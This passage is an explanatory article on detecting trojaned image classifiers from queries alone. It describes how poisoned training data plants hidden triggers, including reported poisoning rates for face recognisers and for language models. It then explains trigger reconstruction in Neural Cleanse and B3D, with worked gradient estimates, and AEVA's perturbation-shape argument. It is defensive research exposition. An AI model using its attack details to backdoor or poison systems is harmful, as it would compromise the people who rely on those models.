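# Black-box detection of trojaned models with extreme-value analysis and limited data

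## What a hidden trigger is and what an inspector can observe

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker has planted in a machine-learning model. When the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger, the model gives the output that the attacker chose. On other inputs, it works as its owner expects. Research on backdoors began with image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list, and most methods for finding backdoors through queries alone still apply to these classifiers.

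The danger arises because many organisations use models whose training somebody else controlled. They download a model from a public repository, pay a company to train one, or buy access to one that runs on the seller's servers. These organisations often have little or no view of the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-year programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, that concentrated on inspecting finished models for this reason.

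### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Training adjusts a classifier's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions match the labels on a large set of examples. Training does not distinguish features that should determine a label from features that only happen to predict it, and an attacker who controls some of the examples can exploit this.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained hidden triggers into classifiers for US traffic signs. Their dataset held 8,612 images of stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They pasted a picture about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of some signs, using a yellow square for one network, a bomb for another and a flower for a third. They relabelled the stamped stop signs as speed-limit signs and trained on the clean and stamped images together. The networks classified 90 to 94% of triggered stop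 signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2% for the three backdoored networks, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one. The backdoored networks would therefore have passed a buyer's usual acceptance test, which measures accuracy on clean images held back from training. The network with the bomb trigger did get only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs right, against 88.3% for the honest network, but a buyer normally has no honest network to compare with. Retraining did not fully remove the backdoor's effect. When Gu and colleagues adapted a backdoored US network to Swedish signs, its accuracy fell from 74.9% on clean images to 61.6% on triggered ones, while a network adapted from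 an honest original lost only 2.5 points.

Attackers most often plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, but an attacker with the model file can also edit the weights directly or build the backdoor into the network's architecture. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that flip a single bit of the stored weights. An inspector who only sends queries cannot tell which method was used, but does not need to know this to judge the model's behaviour.

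### The trigger as a formula

Most query-based detection starts from one description of what the attacker does to an image. In the notation of Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, it is:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Here x is the clean image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and x′ is the triggered image. The pattern p is a second image of the same size. The mask m is a list of zeros and ones, and the multiplication is entry by entry. The pattern replaces the original pixel wherever the mask is 1, and the original stays wherever the mask is 0. For the yellow square, the mask is 1 inside a small square at the bottom of the sign and 0 everywhere else, and the pattern is yellow inside that square. The trigger's size is the sum of the mask's entries. A 4 × 4 square on a 32 × 32 image covers 16 of 1,024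 pixels, or about 1.6%.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker picks a target label, applies the formula to some of the training images and changes their labels to the target. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered, and it can be tiny. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, attacked face-recognition networks with a training set of around 600,000 images. About 50 poisoned images, less than 0.01% of the set, were enough to make the networks identify over 90% of triggered faces as the target person. For language models, the number of poisoned documents may matter more than the rate. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the number an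 attacker needs stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, so the necessary rate falls.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label. Papers differ slightly in which inputs they count. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) leaves out images whose true label is already the target, since a model without a backdoor would return that label anyway. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) includes them. On a test set of ten equally large classes, a trigger with no effect on an accurate model would score about 10% if those images are included and about 0% if they are left out. The difference shrinks as the success rate approaches 100%, so it matters more for weak attacks than for strong ones.

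### Kinds of trigger, kinds of labelling

Attackers have moved well beyond stickers. The main types are these:

- A patch trigger overwrites a small region with a fixed pattern, as on the road signs in *BadNets*.
- A blended trigger mixes a faint second picture into the whole image. Chen and colleagues compute α·k + (1 − α)·x, where k is the added picture and α the strength of the mix. The attacker can keep α low in the training data, to escape notice, and raise it when using the backdoor.
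- A clean-label attack leaves the poisoned images correctly labelled. Simply stamping a trigger on correct images of the target class works badly, because the network can learn those images from their content. Turner and colleagues first distort the images so that they are hard to classify, which leaves the trigger as the easier thing to learn.
- A warping trigger bends the image. *WaNet* (2021) uses a distortion so small and smooth that people do not notice it.
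- Sample-specific triggers differ from one image to the next. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), a second neural network generates faint noise for each image, and the noise encodes a piece of text that stands for the target label.
- A semantic trigger is a feature of the scene itself, such as a rare car colour. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that the attacker then need not alter the input at all when using the backdoor.

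The formula fits some of these much better than others. It describes a patch exactly. It also describes a blended trigger if the mask may hold fractions, with every entry equal to α, but then the mask covers the whole image instead of a few pixels. Warping moves pixels instead of overwriting them, sample-specific attacks have no single mask and pattern to recover, and a semantic trigger may have no added pattern. A detector that looks for an unusually small mask is therefore looking mainly for patches. The term "clean-label" describes how the backdoor got into the model, so the finished model may respond to an ordinary patch, which an inspector would search for in the usual way.

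Attacks also differ in which labels the model gives to triggered inputs. In an all-to-one attack, every triggered input gets the same target label. In an all-to-all attack, each source class has its own target. Gu and colleagues trained a network to classify a triggered handwritten 3 as a 4, a triggered 4 as a 5 and so on, and it did so on more than 99% of triggered images. One-to-one attacks affect triggered images from only one source class. These differences matter a lot to an inspector because an all-to-one backdoor makes one class stand out, while an all-to-all backdoor may not.

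### What the inspector has to work with

An inspector with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradients make the search for a trigger much easier because they show how to change every pixel at once to improve a candidate trigger.

Without the weights, the inspector can observe only the model's answers to queries. Under score access, each query returns a probability for every class, such as 0.91 for "stop", 0.06 for "speed limit" and 0.03 for "warning". Under label-only access, the same query returns only "stop". Suppose the inspector adds a few yellow pixels and the probability of "speed limit" rises from 0.06 to 0.08. With scores, the inspector can see the rise, which is a sign that the search is moving in the right direction. With labels alone, the answer stays "stop" until the change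 to the image is big enough to alter the predicted class. Dong and colleagues assume score access, while Guo, Li and Liu (2021) assume label-only access in *AEVA*.

Some arrangements lie in between. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), the inspector has no images, weights or gradients, but can feed numbers directly into the model's last stage, its head, and read the raw class scores. A remote service that accepts only whole images would not allow this.

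Besides access to the model, an inspector wants several clean examples, which are correctly labelled inputs without a trigger. Several are useful because a trigger, by definition, works on many different inputs. Guo and colleagues assume 40 images per class. A few methods can use synthetic images instead.

Reference models are scarcer. These are models that the inspector knows to be clean or backdoored, usually from having trained them, and a detector can learn from them to tell the two apart. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) takes this approach and trains its reference models without knowing the attacker's method. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, count more than 1,000 models in each of two earlier detectors of this sort. Their own needs fewer than 30, but the inspector must have the complete clean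 training set and know how the seller was supposed to train the model. Popovic and colleagues set out to help a buyer who has neither, and who must decide whether to put a single model into service using only a small clean sample and no view of the model's internals.

The label "black-box" does not reliably show which of these positions a paper assumes, so it is safer to choose a detector by checking which quantities its algorithm computes. Chen, Fu and colleagues present *DeepInspect* as the first black-box trojan detector and say the inspector needs to know only the input size, the number of classes and the confidence scores. But the method first reconstructs training images by gradient descent on the suspect model's output, then trains a second network to produce triggers, using the suspect model to supply the training signal. As described, both steps need gradients from inside the model.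 Dong and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both object on this ground, and they seem to be right. The method does work without clean data. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a later paper from the DeepInspect group, still lists the method as black-box.

### Judging a model and filtering its inputs

"Backdoor detection" can mean deciding whether a model contains a backdoor or deciding whether an input to a deployed model contains a trigger.

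Several well-known black-box methods do only the second job. STRIP perturbs each incoming image in many ways and measures how much the predicted class varies. If it hardly varies, something in the image is probably overriding the rest. SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values and checks whether the prediction holds, because triggered images tend to keep their label when scaled. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) introduces TRIM, which cuts the image into regions, repaints candidate regions one at a time and queries the model again. If the prediction changes, TRIM treats the region as suspicious and repaints it before the final prediction.

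Such filters can be useful, and TRIM needs neither clean examples nor class scores. But a filter can detect a trigger only when an attacker sends one, so it can't help a buyer who must accept or reject the model beforehand and has never seen a triggered input. The buyer has the harder task of finding or inferring the trigger from clean data, but has the advantage of time to send many thousands of queries.

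### Adversarial perturbations in honest models

An inspector can't identify a trojaned model just by finding inputs that fool it, because clean models can be fooled too. An adversarial perturbation is a change, usually a very small one, computed for a particular input to make the model misclassify it. Berta and colleagues give the standard definition, in which an adversarial example is an image that lies within a small distance ε of a correctly classified image x but gets a different label. The usual way to find one is to follow the gradient towards higher error, and an inspector without access to gradients can estimate them from repeated queries.

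Adversarial examples can fool a model that nobody has tampered with. Gu and colleagues compare them to bugs in a non-malicious model, whereas a backdoor is put there on purpose. In practice, an attacker normally computes a new adversarial perturbation for each image, while one trigger works on nearly all of them. These differences are not absolute, since researchers have found universal perturbations that fool clean models on many images at once, and Reese and colleagues report "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model picks up from accidental regularities in its training data, such as cows that always stand on grass.

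Finding a change that pushes images into a class therefore proves very little. An inspector has to check whether one class needs a far smaller change than the others, or whether the change has an unusual shape. Even then, the test measures vulnerability, not intent. Popovic and colleagues accept this limit and count any trigger with a high success rate as a backdoor vulnerability, whether deliberate or accidental. That is reasonable when deciding whether to deploy the model, but not when deciding whether to accuse the supplier.

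### How to read a detector's results

Researchers evaluate a detector on models they already know to be clean or backdoored. The true-positive rate is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. The attack success rate is instead measured over inputs to a single model.

Most detectors give each model a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold, so the detection rate and the false-alarm rate both depend on the threshold. Suppose two backdoored models score 9 and 4, and three clean ones score 5, 2 and 1. A threshold of 6 catches one backdoored model and raises no false alarms. A threshold of 3 catches both but also flags one of the three clean models. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random backdoored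 model scores higher than a random clean one. In this example, the backdoored model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

A high AUROC is of limited help to an inspector with a single model, who needs a threshold but has no reference models from which to set one. Berta and colleagues choose their threshold by maximising the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate over their reference models. Without reference models, inspectors usually compare the suspect model's classes with one another instead.

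The reliability of an alarm also depends on the share of real-world models that have backdoors. If that share is 1 in 100, a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% would flag 90 of the 100 backdoored models and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones in a set of 10,000. About 85% of its alarms would be false. An alarm from such a detector is a reason to inspect the model further, but only weak grounds for rejecting it outright.

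An inspection therefore runs in roughly this order:

1. Establish access: whether the model returns scores or labels, how many clean examples are at hand, and how many queries the budget or the supplier permits.
2. Search or probe. B3D, the method of Dong and colleagues, and DeBackdoor search for a working trigger, while AEVA probes the model with adversarial perturbations and studies their shape.
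3. Score the result, often with one number for each class.
4. Decide, by comparing those numbers with each other or with a threshold fixed in advance.
5. Check. If the search has produced a candidate trigger, apply it to clean images that played no part in the search and count how many go to the suspected label.

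## Reconstructing a trigger from confidence scores

Trigger reconstruction searches for a small change that sends many different inputs to one class. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this search to detect backdoors when the inspector has the model's weights. B3D minimises the same quantity using only queries, so it is easier to start with the white-box version.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, A, B and C. In a clean model, a single change that makes the model classify every picture of B and C as A usually has to be large, because it must outweigh whatever each picture shows. If an attacker has planted a trigger for A, adding the trigger to the pictures is enough, so the smallest change that works is no larger than the trigger. Attackers tend to keep triggers small to avoid notice, so A should need a much smaller change than B or C. An inspector can check for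 this difference without knowing the trigger or the target label.

### The Neural Cleanse objective

For each class c, Wang and colleagues look for the mask m and pattern p that minimise this loss over a set of clean images:

ℓ(c, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

As before, x′ is the clean image with the trigger applied, and f(x′) is the model's list of class probabilities for it. The first term, the cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of class c. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 2.3 when it is 0.10. The second term is the sum of the mask's entries, |m|, multiplied by a weight λ that sets the penalty for each covered pixel. A smaller λ gives a more reliable trigger but a larger mask. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the trigger still makes the model classify more than 99% of the clean images as c.

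The inspector repeats the search for every class and then applies an outlier rule to the mask sizes. In the sample output published with the *Neural Cleanse* code, for a backdoored traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes, the median mask size is 64.5, and the rule flags only class 33, whose mask size is 16.1. Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts, and the method flagged all six and none of the clean ones. It was less precise about which classes were infected. In a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, it flagged the true target and 23 others. Searching every class in that model took 5.2 hours, but stopping most of the searches early reduced this to 1.3 hours.

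Reconstructing a trigger is difficult for a query-only inspector because there are so many unknowns. For a 32 × 32 colour image, the mask has 1,024 entries and the pattern has 3,072, which makes 4,096 numbers to adjust. Wang and colleagues adjust them with Adam, the method for following noisy gradients that Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014). An inspector with access to the weights can compute the derivatives for all 4,096 numbers with about as much work as running the model. An inspector without the weights could change one number at a time and measure the effect on the loss, but a single step would take thousands of queries per image.

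The mask must also vary continuously, because gradients can't be computed with respect to entries that are only ever 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues therefore let each mask entry take any value from 0 to 1, although the attacks they studied used only 0 and 1.

White-box detectors still search class by class in this way. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) runs gradient descent for each class of a model that matches images to text. It caps the change to any pixel value at 4/255 and maximises the gap between the class's score and the highest score of any other class, whereas Neural Cleanse shrinks a mask. Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI programme's competitions, especially as the models grew larger.

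### Replacing gradients with random draws

In B3D, Dong and colleagues keep the Neural Cleanse objective but minimise it differently. They build on a general technique from *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011). The algorithm maintains a probability distribution over candidates instead of improving a single one. It draws candidates at random, measures the loss of each, and shifts the distribution towards those with lower loss.

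B3D describes its distribution with two lists of numbers, θm for the mask and θp for the pattern. The numbers can take any value, and the function g(θ) = ½(tanh θ + 1) maps them to the range from 0 to 1.

- **Mask.** Each entry is a separate coin flip (a Bernoulli distribution) that comes up 1 with probability g(θm). Every mask drawn consists of zeros and ones.
- **Pattern.** The algorithm adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 to θp and passes the result through g, so every pattern drawn has valid pixel values.

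F(m, p) is the loss for one mask m and pattern p. B3D minimises J, the average of F over the distribution of masks and patterns. Although each mask entry is either on or off, the probability that it is on varies smoothly, so J has a gradient with respect to θm and θp.

Queries can estimate that gradient because of an identity that Wierstra and colleagues call the log-likelihood trick. If π(m) is the probability of drawing mask m, then J is the sum of F(m) · π(m) over all masks. Only π depends on θ, and the derivative of π equals π times the derivative of log π. So

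∇J = average of F(m) · ∇ log π(m)

The model enters this formula only through F, which the inspector gets by stamping images and reading the returned probabilities. The other factor belongs to a distribution that the inspector chose, so its derivative needs only pen and paper. For one pixel, with g short for g(θ):

1. The log-probability of the draw is log π = m · log g + (1 − m) · log(1 − g).
2. Its derivative with respect to g is m/g − (1 − m)/(1 − g), which simplifies to (m − g) / (g(1 − g)).
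3. The derivative of g with respect to θ is ½(1 − tanh² θ), which equals 2g(1 − g).
4. Multiplying the two derivatives cancels g(1 − g) and leaves 2(m − g).

With k random masks m₁ to mₖ, the estimated gradient for the mask is therefore

(1/k) · Σ F(mⱼ, g(θp)) · 2(mⱼ − g(θm))

The same identity gives the estimate for the pattern. With ε₁ to εₖ as lists of standard Gaussian noise, it is

(1/(kσ)) · Σ F(g(θm), g(θp + σεⱼ)) · εⱼ

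Each formula fixes the other part of the trigger at its current central value, an approximation that saves queries. The algorithm therefore tests patterns through a partly transparent mask, g(θm), until the mask probabilities settle near 0 or 1.

One iteration for a class c then runs as follows:

1. Pick a random batch of clean images.
2. Draw 50 masks, stamp the current pattern through each onto the batch, and compute the losses from the model's probabilities.
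3. Draw 50 noisy patterns, stamp each through the current mask, and compute those losses too.
4. Put the losses into the two formulas to get the estimated gradients.
5. Update θm and θp with Adam at a learning rate of 0.05, and adjust λ as in Neural Cleanse.

After the search converges, rounding g(θm) at 0.5 gives the mask, and g(θp) is the pattern. Dong and colleagues chose k = 50 because fewer draws make the gradient noisy and more draws require more queries, but any value from 20 to 100 gave similar results.

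B3D also omits the natural gradient, which gives Natural Evolution Strategies its name. The natural gradient is rescaled to account for how spread out the distribution is. Wierstra and colleagues use it because plain gradients become unstable when the algorithm also learns the width of its Gaussian, but B3D keeps that width fixed. For the mask, the rescaling would divide the gradient by 4g(1 − g), which approaches zero as a pixel's probability g approaches 0 or 1. At g = 0.01, it would multiply the gradient by about 25, just when the search should be converging.

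### One update on four pixels

Take an image with four pixels, and suppose that covering the fourth with the current pattern activates the backdoor. The probability of class c is 0.90 when a mask covers that pixel and 0.10 when it does not. Set λ to 0.2 and start with θm = 0 everywhere, so that each pixel has a 50% chance of being covered. Four draws are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Mask drawn | Cross-entropy | Size cost | Loss |
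|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0 1 0 0 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 0 0 1 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 1 1 0 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 2.9 |

Since g is 0.5, the factor 2(m − g) is +1 for a covered pixel and −1 for an uncovered one. The gradient estimate is (0.5 − 2.5 + 0.5 − 2.9)/4 = −1.1 for the fourth pixel, (−0.5 + 2.5 − 0.5 + 2.9)/4 = 1.1 for the second, and 0.1 for the first and third. The algorithm moves against the gradient, so it becomes more likely to cover the fourth pixel and less likely to cover the others.

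Averaging over all 16 masks gives the exact gradient, −1.0 for the fourth pixel and 0.1 for each of the others. The estimate for the second pixel is eleven times too large because both masks that covered it happened to miss the fourth. Errors like this are why the method draws 50 masks, and a real image has far more pixels whose effects must be separated.

Adam limits the effect of errors in the gradient estimates by dividing a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. On the first step, both averages contain a single gradient, so the ratio is +1 or −1 and every entry of θm moves by the learning rate, 0.05, whatever the gradient's size. The probability of covering the fourth pixel rises from 0.5 to 0.525, and the other three fall to 0.475. Over later steps, if a pixel's gradient estimates keep changing sign, their average stays near zero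 and its entry hardly moves, while the fourth pixel's entry keeps moving in the same direction.

### Detection results with clean images

Dong and colleagues trained 572 image classifiers to test this. All used ResNet-18, a standard network design. They inserted the backdoors by poisoning the training data, as in *BadNets*.

- For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they trained 50 clean models and 150 backdoored ones. The triggers were squares of 1 × 1, 2 × 2 or 3 × 3 pixels with random colours and positions.
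- For GTSRB, the German traffic-sign benchmark with 43 classes, they trained 43 clean models and 129 backdoored ones, with the same three trigger sizes.
- For a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, they trained 50 clean models and 150 backdoored ones, with three fixed 15 × 15 patterns.

They ran B3D alongside Neural Cleanse and TABOR, a white-box method that adds further penalties to the Neural Cleanse objective. These are the shares of models that each method classified correctly as clean or backdoored:

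| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | B3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| GTSRB | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet subset | 96.0% | 95.0% | 96.0% |

So losing access to the weights cost almost nothing in accuracy here. The searches did have plenty of clean data, with 10,000 images for CIFAR-10, 12,630 for GTSRB and 500 for ImageNet. (A variant of B3D makes do with synthetic images.)

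B3D outperforms Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 because it raises fewer false alarms. It wrongly flagged 2 of the 50 clean models, while Neural Cleanse flagged 8. The two methods detected almost the same number of the 150 backdoored models, 147 for B3D and 148 for Neural Cleanse. On the ImageNet subset, B3D raised no false alarms but missed 8 backdoored models, 7 of them with the same trigger pattern.

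A correct verdict on the model can still come with a wrong account of the attack, so Dong and colleagues sort the results into four cases. In Case I, the method flags a backdoored model and names only the true target class. In Case II, it names the true class and one or more others. Case III covers false alarms on clean models, and also backdoored models for which it names only wrong classes. In Case IV it names no class, which is right for a clean model and a miss for a backdoored one. B3D's results were:

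| Models | True class only | True class and others | Wrong classes only | No class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | – | – | 2 | 48 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 × 1 trigger | 36 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 trigger | 47 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 × 3 trigger | 47 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| GTSRB, clean | – | – | 0 | 43 |
| GTSRB, 1 × 1 trigger | 10 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| GTSRB, 2 × 2 trigger | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
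| GTSRB, 3 × 3 trigger | 34 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

B3D correctly classified every GTSRB model as clean or backdoored, but it was often imprecise about which class the attacker had targeted. With one-pixel triggers, it flagged all 43 backdoored models but identified the true target class alone in only 10. B3D's random sampling is not the main cause, since Neural Cleanse managed only 14 with full gradients. Dong and colleagues suggest that poisoning for one class can also create shortcuts to others, and they show a CIFAR-10 model with a backdoor planted for class 0 in which B3D also found a tiny working trigger for class 9. The clean GTSRB models support this explanation. Each had 43 classes that could have produced a stray outlier, yet B3D flagged none of these models, so the extra classes seem to result from the poisoning. They don't matter to an inspector who only needs to decide whether to reject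 a model, but they may leave several candidates for the attacker's target.

The published accuracy figures count a backdoored model as detected even when the method flags only wrong classes. This didn't affect the results above, but it did affect the results when Dong and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with VGG-16, another network design. B3D scored 97.0%, counting four models for which it flagged only wrong classes, and Neural Cleanse scored 98.5%.

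All these triggers were small, solid patches. B3D also detected all 50 models in a test with a faint 3 × 3 patch and 47 of 50 in a test with a clean-label attack. Its assumptions do not hold for other attacks. When Popovic and colleagues later ran B3D on models with warping triggers, it did better than chance only on handwritten digits, their simplest dataset. They also point out that an all-to-all attack can defeat the outlier rule by giving several classes small masks.

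### False alarms and the all-or-nothing mask

Dong and colleagues attribute Neural Cleanse's extra false alarms to its fractional masks. A mask can have a small size by covering a few pixels completely or many pixels faintly. For example, a mask of 0.02 on all 1,024 pixels has a size of about 20, the same as a solid patch of 20 pixels. The faint mask spreads a slight tint over the whole picture, which is closer to the universal adversarial perturbations that can fool clean models than to a patch trigger. If one class of a clean model is sensitive to such a tint, its mask comes out unusually small and the outlier rule flags it.

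In one clean CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse found a faint, widespread mask of size 20.5 for class 1, against a median of about 36 over the ten classes, and wrongly flagged it. Class 1 also had the smallest mask under B3D, but its size was 31.6 against a median of about 42, and B3D did not flag it.

B3D gets little benefit from faint masks because it scores masks of zeros and ones. A pixel with a mask probability of 0.02 is absent from 98% of the draws and completely overwritten in the rest, so no draw produces the tint. The search does better by pushing each probability towards 0 or 1. (The sizes that Dong and colleagues report are sums of these probabilities, so they are not whole numbers.)

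The mechanism is convincing, but there is only weak evidence that it matters much in practice. The difference of 2 versus 8 false alarms comes from one set of 50 clean models. On the ImageNet subset the difference was 0 versus 2, and with VGG-16 both methods raised one false alarm in 50.

### Why the reconstruction differs from the planted trigger

The search often returns a trigger that is smaller than the attacker's, in a different place and with different colours. On CIFAR-10, the planted 3 × 3 triggers covered 9 pixels, while the masks that B3D found had an average size of 3.5. The reconstructed triggers still made the models classify 98.9% of images as the target class. On the ImageNet subset, the planted triggers covered 225 pixels, while the reconstructions averaged between 23 and 86 in size, depending on the pattern, and did not resemble the originals.

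A reconstructed trigger can be smaller than the planted one, partly because the objective penalises every covered pixel. If half of a sticker is enough to activate the backdoor, the search removes the other half. Wang and colleagues saw this in a face recogniser, where the search reconstructed a planted square of 576 pixels as a mask of size 171.

The rest of the mismatch comes from what the model learned. Training does not force a network to respond only to the exact trigger, so the network usually responds to similar patterns too. Dong and colleagues took five CIFAR-10 models with one-pixel triggers and moved each trigger to every position in the image. Each worked at many other positions, and a search can settle on any of them. The mismatch was larger in two face recognisers that Wang and colleagues obtained from another group, whose attack designs the trigger to excite chosen neurons.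 In one of these, the planted trigger had size 3,481, while the reconstruction had size 311 and was in a different part of the image.

A reconstruction can also be incomplete. When Dong and colleagues planted two triggers for the same class in one model, B3D flagged the model but recovered only one trigger. Removing or blocking the trigger that the search finds may therefore leave the attacker with another.

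A reconstructed trigger that differs from the planted one still generally exploits the same backdoor. In Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign model, the neurons that respond most strongly to the planted trigger had an average activation of 43 on clean images, 304 with the planted trigger and 270 with the reconstructed one. Dong and colleagues used reconstructed triggers to detect triggered images without looking inside the model. They stamped the reconstructed trigger on each incoming image and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The probabilities change a great deal for a clean image but hardly at all for one that already carries the attacker's trigger, because the model was already assigning it to the target class. With B3D's reconstructions, this test separated triggered images from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all three datasets.

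## Why a backdoor can concentrate adversarial perturbations in a few pixels

An inspector who sees only labels can't compute the loss that B3D minimises. In AEVA, Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by examining the shape of adversarial perturbations instead of searching for the trigger. They compute perturbations that push clean images towards each class in turn. If the model has a backdoor, they expect the perturbations towards the target label to concentrate in a few pixels, while those towards other classes spread over the image.

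The paper supports this claim with an inequality, two lemmas about models much simpler than a deep network, and an experiment, which is the strongest evidence of the three.

### From a trigger to an added perturbation

If μ stands for m · p, which is the pattern inside the mask and zero elsewhere, the trigger formula x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p becomes

x′ = x + μ − m · x

The term μ is the same for every image, which makes it a universal adversarial perturbation. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* describes backdoors as closely related to these perturbations.

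The last term, −m · x, erases whatever the image showed under the mask, so it differs from image to image. Guo and colleagues drop it and bound the error. If no partial derivative of the loss is larger than C, then adding h to the input changes the loss by at most C · ‖h‖₁, where the L1 norm ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of h's entries. Here h is −m · x. Pixel values are at most 1, so its L1 norm is at most the number of masked pixels, which gives

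reconstruction loss ≤ adversarial loss + C · ‖μ‖₀

The reconstruction loss is the average cross-entropy on images stamped with the trigger, without the penalty for mask size. The adversarial loss is the same average with μ added to the images instead of the trigger, and ‖μ‖₀ is the number of pixels that μ changes.

Minimising a count of changed pixels is intractable for inputs as large as images, so Guo and colleagues make the usual substitution and penalise the L1 norm instead:

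minimise over μ: Σ ℓ(c, f(x + μ)) + λ · ‖μ‖₁

The two penalties differ because many faint changes can have as small an L1 norm as one large change, as with Neural Cleanse's fractional masks.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose C is 1 and the trigger covers 16 pixels of a greyscale image. The two losses may then differ by as much as 16, while random guessing among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of only 2.3. The bound also breaks down for a black trigger. Black pixels have the value 0, so μ is zero everywhere and the count is 0, although a black square can work perfectly well as a trigger. (Counting the masked pixels instead of the non-zero entries of μ repairs this.)

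A tighter bound wouldn't help much, because it would still relate the values of two losses, while AEVA relies on where in the image the perturbation lies. The objective also uses a single μ for all images, but AEVA computes a separate perturbation for each image, and clean models are vulnerable to per-image perturbations too. So the bound is a reason to look at adversarial perturbations, but it doesn't show that a backdoor changes their shape.

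### The linear case

The first lemma about shape concerns a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, θ · x. Guo and colleagues fit the weights θ by minimising squared error on N_o clean examples and N_b backdoor examples. The proof goes as follows:

1. All backdoor examples have the same values δ on the masked inputs and the same label y_t. Their other inputs vary and, by assumption, average zero.
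2. The best weights are (XᵀX + X̂ᵀX̂)⁻¹(XᵀY + X̂ᵀŶ), where X and Y hold the clean inputs and labels, and X̂ and Ŷ hold the backdoor ones.
3. As N_b grows, the backdoor terms swamp the clean ones. Inputs that vary can't help to predict a label that never does, so their weights go to zero. The weights on the masked inputs approach y_t · δ/‖δ‖², where ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of δ. (The published formula inverts a matrix that has no inverse if the trigger covers more than one input. The expression here is the solution with the smallest weights.)
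4. The adversarial perturbation should make (θ · (x + μ) − y_t)² small. The gradient of this with respect to μ is 2(θ · (x + μ) − y_t) · θ, a single number times θ. A search that starts from μ = 0 and follows the gradient therefore always moves along θ, and the perturbation has the same proportions as the weights.

It follows that the share of the perturbation outside the mask goes to zero as N_b goes to infinity.

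Suppose a linear model has four inputs with weights (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 3.0), and the trigger covers the fourth input. If an image scores 0.4 and the target is 1, the gradient of the squared error is 2(0.4 − 1) = −1.2 times the weights. A step of size 0.05 against the gradient gives the perturbation μ = (0.012, 0.012, 0.012, 0.18), which raises the score to about 0.95. The fourth input receives 0.18 of the total change of 0.216, or 83%, and further steps keep that share. With four equal weights, each input would receive 25%.

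The proof omits the L1 penalty, and including it would change the result. Under an L1 penalty, the smallest change that raises the score by a given amount alters only the input with the largest weight. Raising the score by 0.6 takes a change of 0.2 in the fourth input or 3.0 in any other, so the exact solution puts 100% of the change on the fourth. But a clean model with weights (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) would also get all of its perturbation on one input, at least until that input reached the end of its range. Solving the stated objective exactly would therefore hide the difference that AEVA is designed to detect. As Guo and colleagues describe it, their algorithm avoids this problem because it handles the penalty by dividing the estimated gradient by its L1 norm, which changes the gradient's length but not its proportions.

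A more serious problem is that the argument relies on the limit of infinitely many backdoor examples. In that limit, the model gives zero weight to everything outside the trigger's location, so it no longer does its original job, and no attacker would deliver it. In their experiments, Guo and colleagues poison about 10% of the training data, which leaves roughly nine clean examples for each backdoor example.

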